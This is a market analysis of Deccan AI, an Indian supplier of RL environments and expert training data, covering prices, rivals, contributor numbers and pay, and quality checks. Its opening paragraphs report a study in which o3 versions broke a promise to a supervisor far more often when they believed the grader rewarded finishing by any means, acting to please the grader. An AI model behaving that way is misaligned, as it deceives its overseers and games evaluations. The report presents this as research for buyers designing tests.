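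Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

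The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the difference between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

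The tendency also grew across 14 coding tests, though more in some than in others. In these tests, the grader supposedly preferred a different style of code from the model's users or developers. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

The 87% isn't an estimate of how often a commercial agent would break a promise, because the o3 versions were not the model that OpenAI released and the documents gave them false information. The comparison between early and late versions is more useful because it suggests that more RL can make a model act more to satisfy its grader, even if nobody intends it.

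This is awkward for Deccan AI, which sells both training environments and evaluations. An agent trained with its verifiers might do well on an evaluation that uses similar ones because it has learned what they reward. It might also behave better when there are signs that Helix is scoring its work. A customer could guard against this by having a different team write some of the tests, and by checking real cases afterwards against criteria not used in training.

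## What buyers, prices and rival companies show about the market

Labs and their suppliers rarely publish prices, so the most detailed public account of this market comes from interviews. In a study published by early 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and start-ups that build RL environments, half in conversation and half in writing.

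They don't explain how they chose these people or how many came from each kind of company. A small sample like this can show which prices insiders consider normal, especially when buyers and sellers give the same figure, but it can't show the average price or the size of the market. Founders who sell environments also benefit if others believe prices are high.

### What labs pay

Several interviewees, including a founder who sells tasks and a researcher at a newer lab that probably buys them, said that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. At the usual prices, the 1,000 training tasks in Surge AI's simulated computer parts shop would sell for $200,000 to $2 million.

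Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One founder said seven figures or more was common, while a researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

The environment itself can cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a simple copy of a website at about $20,000. One of Epoch AI's interviewees put a good copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000. *The data industry is still immature*, a blog post by tomwong001, mentions reports of more than $1 million per environment. These figures may be consistent, because some people use "environment" for the software alone and others include the tasks. For example, a $300,000 copy of Slack plus 700 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 million.

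Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same material to other labs. Suppose a lab would pay $1,000 for a task that its rivals can also buy, or $4,500 for exclusive rights to it. The supplier would earn more from the shared version only by selling it to at least five labs. That is difficult when about five companies account for most of the spending, according to rough industry estimates in the feature article *Feeding the machine*.

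A task often costs a lab less to buy than to use. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A $200 task therefore costs the lab $2,600, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If half of the $200 tasks are useful, the lab pays $5,200 for each useful one. The $2,000 tasks are better value if at least 85% of them are useful. This gives labs a good reason to pay for quality, and it limits how much business a supplier can win by being cheap.

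The need for quality also limits suppliers' growth. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. Another said only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was holding back revenue. A researcher at a newer lab worried that contractors might secretly use language models to do the work. Preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of testing.

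If they are right, Deccan AI's network of more than a million contributors is less of an advantage than it sounds, because rivals can recruit experts too. Rivals can't quickly copy a process that reliably catches mistakes, but the tenfold error in the answer key of Deccan AI's consulting study suggests that its own process had gaps.

### The $25 million in proportion

At the Epoch AI study's prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, $25 million would buy between 12,500 and 125,000 tasks. It is 2.5% of the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on RL environments over a year.

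These comparisons leave out the difference between a task's price and its production cost. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If Deccan AI's costs were similar, $25 million could pay for 18,750 to 187,500 tasks. But Deccan AI also plans to spend the money on enterprise software and robotics data, so only part will go towards tasks.

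A supplier can also fund new work with revenue from earlier work. OOAK, a Paris start-up that turns companies' real emails, chats and project files into training environments, had raised only $3.7 million when it announced annualised revenue of more than $100 million, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026). OOAK based that figure on its average monthly revenue over the previous two months, in which it would have earned about $17 million, several times what it had raised. Investors' money may therefore matter less for making tasks than for things that bring in no revenue at first, such as new software.

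The $1 billion is also an uncertain benchmark. It was only being discussed as a budget in September 2025, and it covered one customer and one kind of product. *Feeding the machine* puts the labs' total spending on data at more than $10 billion in 2025. Computing still costs them much more. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, according to Barber and Denain.

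### Deccan AI and its larger rivals

Mercor is the best-funded of Deccan AI's independent rivals. In November 2026 its chief executive announced a $750 million round that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The round was 30 times the size of Deccan AI's, although some of the money went to employees who sold their shares. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October, which is about the size of Deccan AI's round every three days.

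Surge AI, which grew without investors, had $1.4 billion in revenue in 2025, according to *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). It charged two to five times as much as Scale AI, according to *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (TBPN Digest, 2025). If that is right, the price difference supports the interviewees' view that labs will pay more for quality.

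The latest revenue figure for Turing is much older. Latka's *Turing revenue, valuation & funding*, updated in November 2026, still lists annual revenue of $300 million for December 2024. Turing's *Newsroom* describes that figure as a run rate, so actual sales that year were probably lower.

| Company | Money raised | Revenue | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deccan AI | $25 million (March 2026), plus an undisclosed sum in 2025 | Undisclosed | 118 or 534 employees, depending on the directory; over 1 million contributors (March 2026) |
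| Mercor | About $1.2 billion, including sales by employees (November 2026) | $3 billion annualised (October 2026, estimate) | 5 million experts in its network (November 2026) |
| Surge AI | No outside money reported (March 2026) | $1.4 billion (2025) | About 110 employees (June 2025); about 1 million annotators (early 2026) |
| Turing | $225 million (March 2025) | $300 million annualised (December 2024) | 4,314 employees (March 2025); over 3 million developers (early 2026) |
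| Scale AI | $1.6 billion before 2025, then $14.3 billion from Meta (June 2025) | $870 million or over $1.4 billion (2024) | Over 1,000 employees (June 2025) |

The lower figure for Scale AI comes from Contrary Research and the higher one from Kourabi and Patel. Both figures date from before Meta bought 49% of the company, after which several labs mostly stopped using Scale.

Mercor's revenue includes the money it passes on to contractors. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If two-thirds of that went to contractors, Mercor kept about $200 million for other costs and any profit. A software company with the same revenue would normally keep far more.

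The network figures are even less comparable. Foody says that Mercor's five million experts are "getting paid", but if contractors received two-thirds of $3 billion a year, they would average only $400 each. Contrary Research put the number of active Mercor contractors at just over 30,000 in October 2025. Most people in Mercor's network probably do little or no paid work at any given time, and the same is likely true of Deccan AI's.

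All four rivals offer RL environments that compete with STARK. Turing lists 57 and publishes a sample task like those Deccan AI says it makes. In it, an agent must pick suitable sales prospects from a list of eight names, four of which are decoys. It must also convert prices from rupees to dollars using an exchange rate in a separate file, because without the conversion every amount will be 95 times too high.

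Deccan AI differs most from these rivals in offering to run a customer's back-office work with its own agents. But Invisible Technologies combines automation with a managed workforce. It had $134 million in revenue in 2024 and has raised $144 million, according to Contrary Research.

Deccan AI also has competition in India. Humyn Labs, another Indian company, raised $47 million in November 2026, almost twice what Deccan AI raised eight months earlier.

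Deccan AI looks fairly large compared with most companies that specialize in selling RL environments. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Deccan AI reportedly had around ten customers.

Tenfold growth is also less remarkable in this market than it would be elsewhere. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $34.6 million to $760 million during 2025, according to Sacra, and micro1's rose from $7 million to more than $100 million, according to Contrary Research. Sacra's *Fleet* estimates that Fleet, an environment specialist, grew from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026. These cases also make Deccan AI's claim more believable.

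A supplier's sales are hard to infer from its valuation. Mercor's valuation is about seven times its annualised revenue. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese supplier was valued at 33 times its orders. If Deccan AI was worth $100 million after its round, these multiples would imply sales of between $3 million and $15 million.

### Why a lab might use a smaller supplier

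Training in simulated environments began with mathematics and coding, but Barber and Denain found significant growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder expected this work to "explode" in 2026. Founders have an interest in saying so, but sales at Fleet, which makes replicas of business software such as Salesforce and Excel, support the prediction. Coding environments were still the most sought after in January, according to Kourabi and Patel, so Deccan AI's focus on business software puts it in a growing part of the market, but perhaps not the largest.

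Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, expects $100 billion to flow into training data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho argues that language models generalise poorly and that existing data barely covers most economically important skills. Surge AI's experiments are some evidence against his claim about generalisation, since training in one simulated shop also improved results on quite different tasks. Labs would need to buy fewer kinds of training task if models generalised better.

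Some labs also like to have many suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams choose their own environments, which helps small suppliers because they need to convince only one team.

In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo of The Information reports that contracts with individual teams range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a young supplier can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue. Three contracts worth $1 million a quarter each would bring in $12 million a year.

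Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic uses so many suppliers because it probably wants environments to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers and falling prices. Investors would then help pay for Anthropic's training data by covering the losses of companies that compete for its business.

Lower costs in India should help Deccan AI, but probably not much in selling to the labs. Suppose a rival sells a task for $1,000 and pays its contractors $667. If Deccan AI could get the same work done for half as much, it could charge $667 and keep half. The lab would save $333, but that is only about 10% of its total cost once the $2,400 for computing is included, and a slightly higher share of faulty tasks would cancel the saving.

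Rivals can hire in India too. Mercor began by matching Indian developers with American start-ups, and India was its largest source of talent in 2025, according to Contrary Research. Deccan AI may have lower management and engineering costs than a company based in San Francisco, but it hasn't published its prices or margins. Any cost advantage may be more useful for EnterpriseOS, where people work alongside the agents and customers are likely to compare its price with an outsourcing firm's.

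### Why the labs might not need it

Even the largest suppliers depend on a few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make AI models, according to The Information.

These buyers can leave quickly. When Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that OpenAI would keep using Scale AI. About a week later, OpenAI was phasing it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI said it had for some months been looking for more expertise than Scale AI could provide. Google also planned to leave.

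Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure* compares changing data suppliers to changing staffing agencies. The AI lab buying the data already sets the tasks, quality standard and pay, so a new supplier mainly has to find people. Handshake, which runs a careers network for students, won business when Scale AI and Mercor ran into trouble. Deccan AI could benefit in the same way, but its own customers could leave just as easily.

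Labs are also doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". The labs want to avoid paying suppliers' margins and keep their training plans secret. For some subjects, such as AI research, they already employ the best experts. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has hired people directly from the start.

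Mercor's margin gives a rough idea of how much a lab could save by hiring contractors itself. If a lab spends $100 million with a supplier that pays two-thirds of it to contractors, the other $33 million covers recruitment, management, checking and profit. The lab saves money if it can recruit and manage the contractors and check their work for less than $33 million. A large lab with steady needs may well manage that, but one that needs 40 tax accountants for two months probably won't, because it would have to build up a team and then dismiss it.

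Labs can also bring only part of the work in-house. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that some labs build their own environments and ask suppliers only for tasks, grading criteria or records of how experts reason. These labs would still need Deccan AI's experts but not its copies of Jira and other software. Software companies may also compete to supply the copies, since a company like Slack knows the unusual cases in its own product best. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and much of the other software that its agents need to learn.

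AI-generated tasks are already replacing paid work in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 changes to public software projects and keeps the 21,336 that it can turn into working tasks. A model writes the installation instructions, and the projects' own tests check the answers. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from the software site GitHub to train one of its models. Buying these tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

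Office work is harder to automate in this way because it seldom comes with tests. Ho points out that even a good record of what one person did doesn't show whether another approach would have worked. This leaves work for Deccan AI's experts, who can decide which other approaches are acceptable. But they may not have to write every task, since Turing has experts create realistic scenarios and then uses AI agents to produce more.

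OOAK makes up for the lack of tests by using real outcomes. If an agent has to order stock, for example, OOAK can compare the agent's work with records of whether the goods reached the warehouse. OOAK pays companies $50,000 to $1 million for access, sometimes more, and about 70 had signed up by December 2026. Deccan AI only imitates real companies' data, which is safer for privacy but may omit details nobody thought to include.

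Well-funded rivals can afford to try several of these methods at once. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. In July it also bought Deeptune, which had raised $43 million less than four months earlier and had built copies of hundreds of business applications. At the $300,000 per copy that one interviewee mentioned, Deccan AI's $25 million would pay for about 83 copies, with nothing left for tasks.

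### Sales in the second half of 2026

Labs seldom announce changes to their data contracts, so suppliers' sales are the best guide to whether labs have been cutting back. The available figures point to growth. Mercor's annualised revenue was $2 billion in June, and the company told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year. If Sacra's estimate is right, Mercor had passed $2.8 billion by the end of October. OOAK attributed its growth to demand from frontier labs in the United States.

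The main known cut was for security reasons. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March and hadn't resumed it by July, according to 茄子. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also says Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. Mercor kept growing without Meta, which suggests that other customers more than made up for the loss, though a supplier with ten customers would find that much harder.

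Demand could still weaken. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow the development of advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support, according to Osawa. A slowdown might reduce purchases of training tasks, though it could increase demand for evaluations. Mercor's sales grew through October, with no sign of a fall in spending.

Mercor expects to depend less on the labs. It forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will together bring it more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi and the payments company Ramp as customers. In November, Foody said that Mercor would build evaluations around companies' own workflows and help them train their own models. Deccan AI is expanding in much the same way, so it will compete with Mercor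 for enterprise customers as well as for the labs.

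## What is known about the people who produce the data

Labs and large companies pay Deccan AI largely for the judgment of its contributors, most of whom appear to be in India. The company has published several figures for how many contributors it has, its maximum hourly pay, and an outline of how it checks their work. The only independent accounts from contributors are a few online reviews. There is more evidence about similar work at other Indian companies, but it doesn't show how Deccan AI treats its contributors.

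### A million people, or 12,000

An undated version of Deccan AI's home page puts the network at 300,000. The network had over 500,000 freelancers in May 2025. CIO Insider's *Deccan AI Launches Expert Network to Power AI Training* (2025) shows that it had already reached more than a million by December, the same figure given in the March 2026 release. After December, either the network grew more slowly or the company stopped updating the number.

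Registered contributors have signed up, vetted contributors have also passed the company's checks, and working contributors are doing paid projects now. CIO Insider reports that the million contributors had registered and gone through a screening, but that only a little over 12,000 had approval to work on complex projects. It doesn't report how many of those were working at the time. A customer that needs tax accountants next week can draw only on the approved group, which would have about 240 people per field if it were split evenly across 50 fields.

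The company also stated on its old home page that raters had worked more than 400,000 hours in total. That is about 80 minutes for each of the 300,000 people in the network, or the work of 200 people employed full time for a year. Most of the network had probably done little or no paid work. The total must have grown since, but the company didn't give a newer one in its announcements of May and December 2025.

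Many people in Mercor's network also get little work, as do many at Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people on low incomes to produce language data. In 2025, Karya had more than 100,000 workers on its platform and paid out $1.29 million between January and July, or about $13 per worker.

Independent estimates of the workforce are much smaller than Deccan AI's figure. The trade body Nasscom estimated in a 2025 report that about 70,000 people in India do data annotation full time or part time. Mohan's *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians* cites this estimate, but also mentions that one company, Indika AI, has 70,000 specialists on call, mostly in India, so Nasscom can't have been counting everyone on such lists. Official statistics don't help, because India's labour force survey has a category for data entry clerks but none for modern AI data work. Marcellus' *India's Data Workers*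 quotes an article that calls these workers "statistically invisible".

### Who counts as the top 1%

Deccan AI's current home page offers customers "India's top 1% experts". For the network's million people to be the top 1% of a group, that group must have at least 100 million members. About 600 million people in India are working or looking for work, so the top 1% of the workforce would be six million people, which could include the whole network. But the workforce includes farm labourers and rickshaw drivers, so being ahead of most of it doesn't show that someone can write a difficult accounting task.

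The phrase makes more sense as an acceptance rate, since 12,000 out of a million is 1.2%. Deccan AI uses it this way on a test page for a hiring service, where it says its vetting lets through "only the top 1%". But that would mean about 99% of the million "domain experts" in accounts of the March round aren't approved for complex work. A low acceptance rate may also reflect a shortage of projects as much as a high standard. If the company has work for 12,000 people, it has little reason to approve many more, however good they are.

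The network includes both specialists and generalists. According to the old home page, 10% of the raters had PhDs, which would have been 30,000 people. On Deccan Experts, its site for contributors, the company names elite colleges but also welcomes "ambitious learners everywhere", and says it values reasoning, writing and attention to detail. CIO Insider lists mothers returning to work, military spouses, people with disabilities and rural students among those the work is meant to suit. Deccan AI Experts' *AI Data Consultant* advert requires strong programming skills, while its *Generalist Freelancer* advert lists clear communication and analytical thinking but doesn't require a degree. This mix is reasonable, because judging the tone of a message to a customer doesn't take a PhD, but a customer can't tell from the size of the network who will do its work.

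### From an application to a paid project

Applicants request an invitation, and the company evaluates their profiles. Those it invites get an induction session, then go through training and assessment before joining a project. Everyone else stays on a waiting list, so the million may include many people who are still waiting.

The contributor site describes the training as hands-on experience of real work, "usually paid", so some people train without pay. This lowers their average hourly pay most when the project that follows is short. Someone who trains for ten unpaid hours and then works 20 hours at ₹600 an hour earns ₹12,000 for 30 hours, or ₹400 an hour. If the project lasted 200 hours, the average would be ₹571.

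Deccan AI pays by the hour, by the task or by a combination of the two. It says contributors learn the rate in advance and are paid in dollars twice a month, on or after the 2nd and the 17th. Contributors paid by the task earn less per hour the longer it takes, so a ₹600 task pays ₹600 an hour if it takes one hour and ₹300 an hour if it takes two.

The adverts for programmers and generalists and Deccan AI Experts' *Journalist Freelancer* all offer up to ₹1,500 an hour, or about $16. A single maximum for such different jobs is probably standard wording rather than a guide to what each one pays. The journalist advert seems especially carelessly written, since the duties it lists include reporting breaking news and interviewing people but nothing that involves training a model.

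According to the advert for programmers, someone averaging three hours a day could earn up to ₹90,000 ($960) a month. That takes 20 days, or 60 hours, of work at the top rate. At ₹500 an hour, the same hours would pay ₹30,000.

Contributors' accounts are mostly favourable about pay. The contributor site has six testimonials, including one from an architect and new mother who was grateful for fair pay and work she could do at her own pace. Another contributor praised the training and said that payments arrived on time. The company chose these statements, but reviewers elsewhere make some of the same points.

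Those reviews concern Soul AI, the platform's earlier name. Three of the four on Glassdoor, an employer-review site, gave it four or five stars. One of these, Glassdoor's *It's legit and pay well* (2025), said there were sometimes no projects to work on. Another liked the pay but complained of a buggy website, poor support and a "very silly" testing system. The fourth, Glassdoor's *Looks like scam they ask pan details after completing the assessments* (2025), gave one star after the platform asked for bank and tax details without any contact from a person. A business needs these details to pay a freelancer, but an applicant who has dealt only with a website has good reason to be wary.

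AmbitionBox's *Soul AI Reviews* (2025) has a slightly larger sample, with 18 reviews by March 2025. They averaged 3.7 out of 5 for pay and 4.0 for work-life balance, but only 2.3 for job security. Three freelancers reported earning between ₹200,000 and ₹600,000 a year, compared with ₹1.08 million for 12 months at the advertised maximum. There are too few reviews to establish what is typical, and some may come from office staff. Still, the reviews on both sites suggest that the work pays fairly well when it is available.

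### How several people check the same item

Deccan AI starts a project by having its most experienced people complete the first samples, which set a standard for everyone else. According to Deccan AI's *Quality Is a Strategy, Not a Step* (2025), the data then passes through three or four layers of review, each intended to catch a different kind of mistake. A separate quality team can stop a project and isn't responsible for how much work gets done. CIO Insider adds that the company uses peer review, planted items with known answers, and software that looks for unusual patterns, which could include a grader answering implausibly fast.

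Other companies use similar methods. *StarFlow* (2025) describes a project in which 24 annotators in India spent three months preparing data, starting with a one-month pilot. Each item went through at least three stages of review.

When a question has a clear answer, such as whether a message to a customer gives the right refund, several people can answer it separately. Masakhane's *Data Quality Control*, a guide from a network of researchers working on African languages, recommends at least two or three people per item. Suppose three annotators are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. In 1,000 items, the majority makes 28 mistakes on average, compared with 100 for one person.

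Shared errors remove much of this improvement. Suppose all three annotators give the same wrong answer on 50 of the 1,000 items, perhaps because they all skip a footnote. If each is still right 90% of the time overall, the majority will be right only about 94.2% of the time and will make 58 mistakes. The annotators' agreement on those 50 items also makes the wrong answers look reliable. Annotators may well share errors if they had the same training or secretly consult the same language model.

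On very hard questions, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single annotator. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, because people who don't know the answer often outvote the one who does.

Adjudication, in which a more senior person settles disagreements, reduces this problem. Three annotators who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 27% of yes-or-no questions, if their errors are independent. An adjudicator who gets 95% of those right brings the overall accuracy to about 98.5% and reads only 270 of the 1,000 items. But when a question misleads all three annotators, they agree on the wrong answer and the adjudicator never sees it.

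Questions with known answers can expose those traps. Masakhane's *Annotation Quality Control* recommends inserting them at random, without telling the annotators. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the medical AI company Qure.ai says it considered comparing three people's answers but chose hidden answer keys instead. The keys have to be right, and some in Deccan AI's consulting study were wrong.

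Judging one person fairly also takes many planted items. Suppose a company drops anyone who gets fewer than 17 out of 20 planted items right. By chance alone, it will drop about 13% of people whose true accuracy is 90% and keep about 23% of those whose true accuracy is 75%.

None of this works as well for rubrics, trajectories or long reports, which have no single right answer. Graders may disagree for good reasons, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, warns against treating the majority's answer as the truth. It also reports that selecting workers for speed lowers quality, which is a risk for any company that pays by the task.

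Careful review by another expert is the main safeguard for such work, and it is cheap in India. Even at ₹1,500 an hour, an extra hour of checking adds $16 to the cost of a task that a lab might buy for $200 to $2,000. Extra review may be the best way for Deccan AI to use its lower labour costs. The company promises data that needs "no rework", but it gives no error rate to support this.

### Data work elsewhere in India

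The shift to expert work that Deccan AI describes is real. *Meet the Indian Experts Training AI Models* (Shaikh, 2025), a report in the business newspaper Mint, describes a medical professional in Kochi who marks organs and abnormalities on foetal ultrasound scans to train systems for hospitals abroad. It names iMerit, Cogito Tech and Pixel Annotation as Indian employers of such experts. In The Straits Times, Mohan profiles a dentist at iMerit who found running a clinic repetitive and now leads 35 annotators on a medical project.

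Mohan also reports that surgeons are too expensive for routine annotation. Companies instead have them teach experienced annotators a narrow skill, such as recognising the parts of the digestive tract. This can work well, but "expert data" may then come from annotators trained by an expert.

Published pay varies widely. NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI Startup Karya Pays Rs 450 an Hour* gives Karya's rates. *GENDIS* (2026), an academic study of YouTube comments, reports what three students and recent graduates in India were paid for their work on it.

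| Work in India | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance work for Deccan AI | Up to ₹1,500 ($16) an hour | Deccan AI Experts |
| Specialist annotation in general | $5 to $7 an hour, as a cost to the employer | Mohan |
| Part-time radiologists or lawyers at Indika AI | $3 to $6 an hour, base rate | Mohan |
| Language data for Karya | ₹450 ($5) an hour, up to $25 for advanced tasks | NDTV |
| Labelling YouTube comments | ₹400 ($4.40) a day | *GENDIS* |

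Deccan AI's maximum pay is more than twice the usual cost of a specialist in India and about half the cost in the United States, which Mohan puts at $25 to $35 an hour. Karya's maximum is higher. Without an average, it isn't possible to say whether Deccan AI pays better than its competitors.

Some workers elsewhere are satisfied. Jaya Manickam, a weaver's daughter who has worked at the data company NextWealth for 12 years, told Mohan that a job near home had given her financial independence and revealed talents she didn't know she had. NextWealth and iMerit lose only about 5% to 10% of their staff a year, which is low for the Indian technology industry. However, iMerit republished the article on its own site, and these workers are employees with steady jobs, a security that freelancers can't count on.

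Other reporting is much less favourable. Data labellers around Delhi told ThePrint about long hours, strict targets and low wages. ThePrint also found that the move from offices to remote work had isolated them further. Remote work suited the architect in Deccan AI's testimonial, who was a new mother, but *The Consensus Trap* notes that some women in South Asia do this work in secret because of restrictive expectations at home.

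Two academic studies help explain why these workers have so little influence. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) found in *Whose AI Dream?* that annotators' work was dictated by the interests and priorities of people above them. In *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024) followed the data team at one Indian start-up. The company organised the team's work around what investors and clients wanted, and the team's relations with the main technical staff kept its contribution hidden. Neither study measures how common these problems are.

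*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports a survey of 63 workers. Among those who had worked for the outsourcing firm Sama, 85.4% reported low pay and 83.3% reported emotional stress. At Majorel Kenya, both figures were 72.7%. Some of the workers were content moderators, who often have to look at disturbing material, so the results may not apply to someone in India who writes accounting tasks.

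### People who film their work for robots

Some of the people who produce robot training data have no connection to the technology industry. Kava and Sigamany (2026) report in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that the American staffing company Instawork paid vendors to wear cameras on their heads. Pay started at ₹300 ($3.20) an hour, but workers complained that the rate kept changing. The company had told a tailor named Sushmitha that a robot might one day do her job. She said this didn't feel okay, but she was getting paid. A woman who films her housework earns just over $2 for an hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026).

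Factory workers may have less choice. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in the southern city of Karur six days a week for $90 a month. She had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what the footage was for. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, called the practice exploitation.

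There are other cases like hers. The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back* draws on interviews with 20 workers from two Delhi factories that had asked them to wear cameras. A Guardian investigation found that factories received money for the footage, while many workers didn't know technology companies might buy it, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*.

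These reports concern other companies, including Instawork and the start-up Egolab.AI, and aren't evidence that Deccan AI records anyone without consent. But Deccan AI sells first-person footage from homes, factories and warehouses, so its customers have reason to ask for proof that each person knew the purpose of the recording and could refuse. They should also ask whether the payment went to the worker or the factory.
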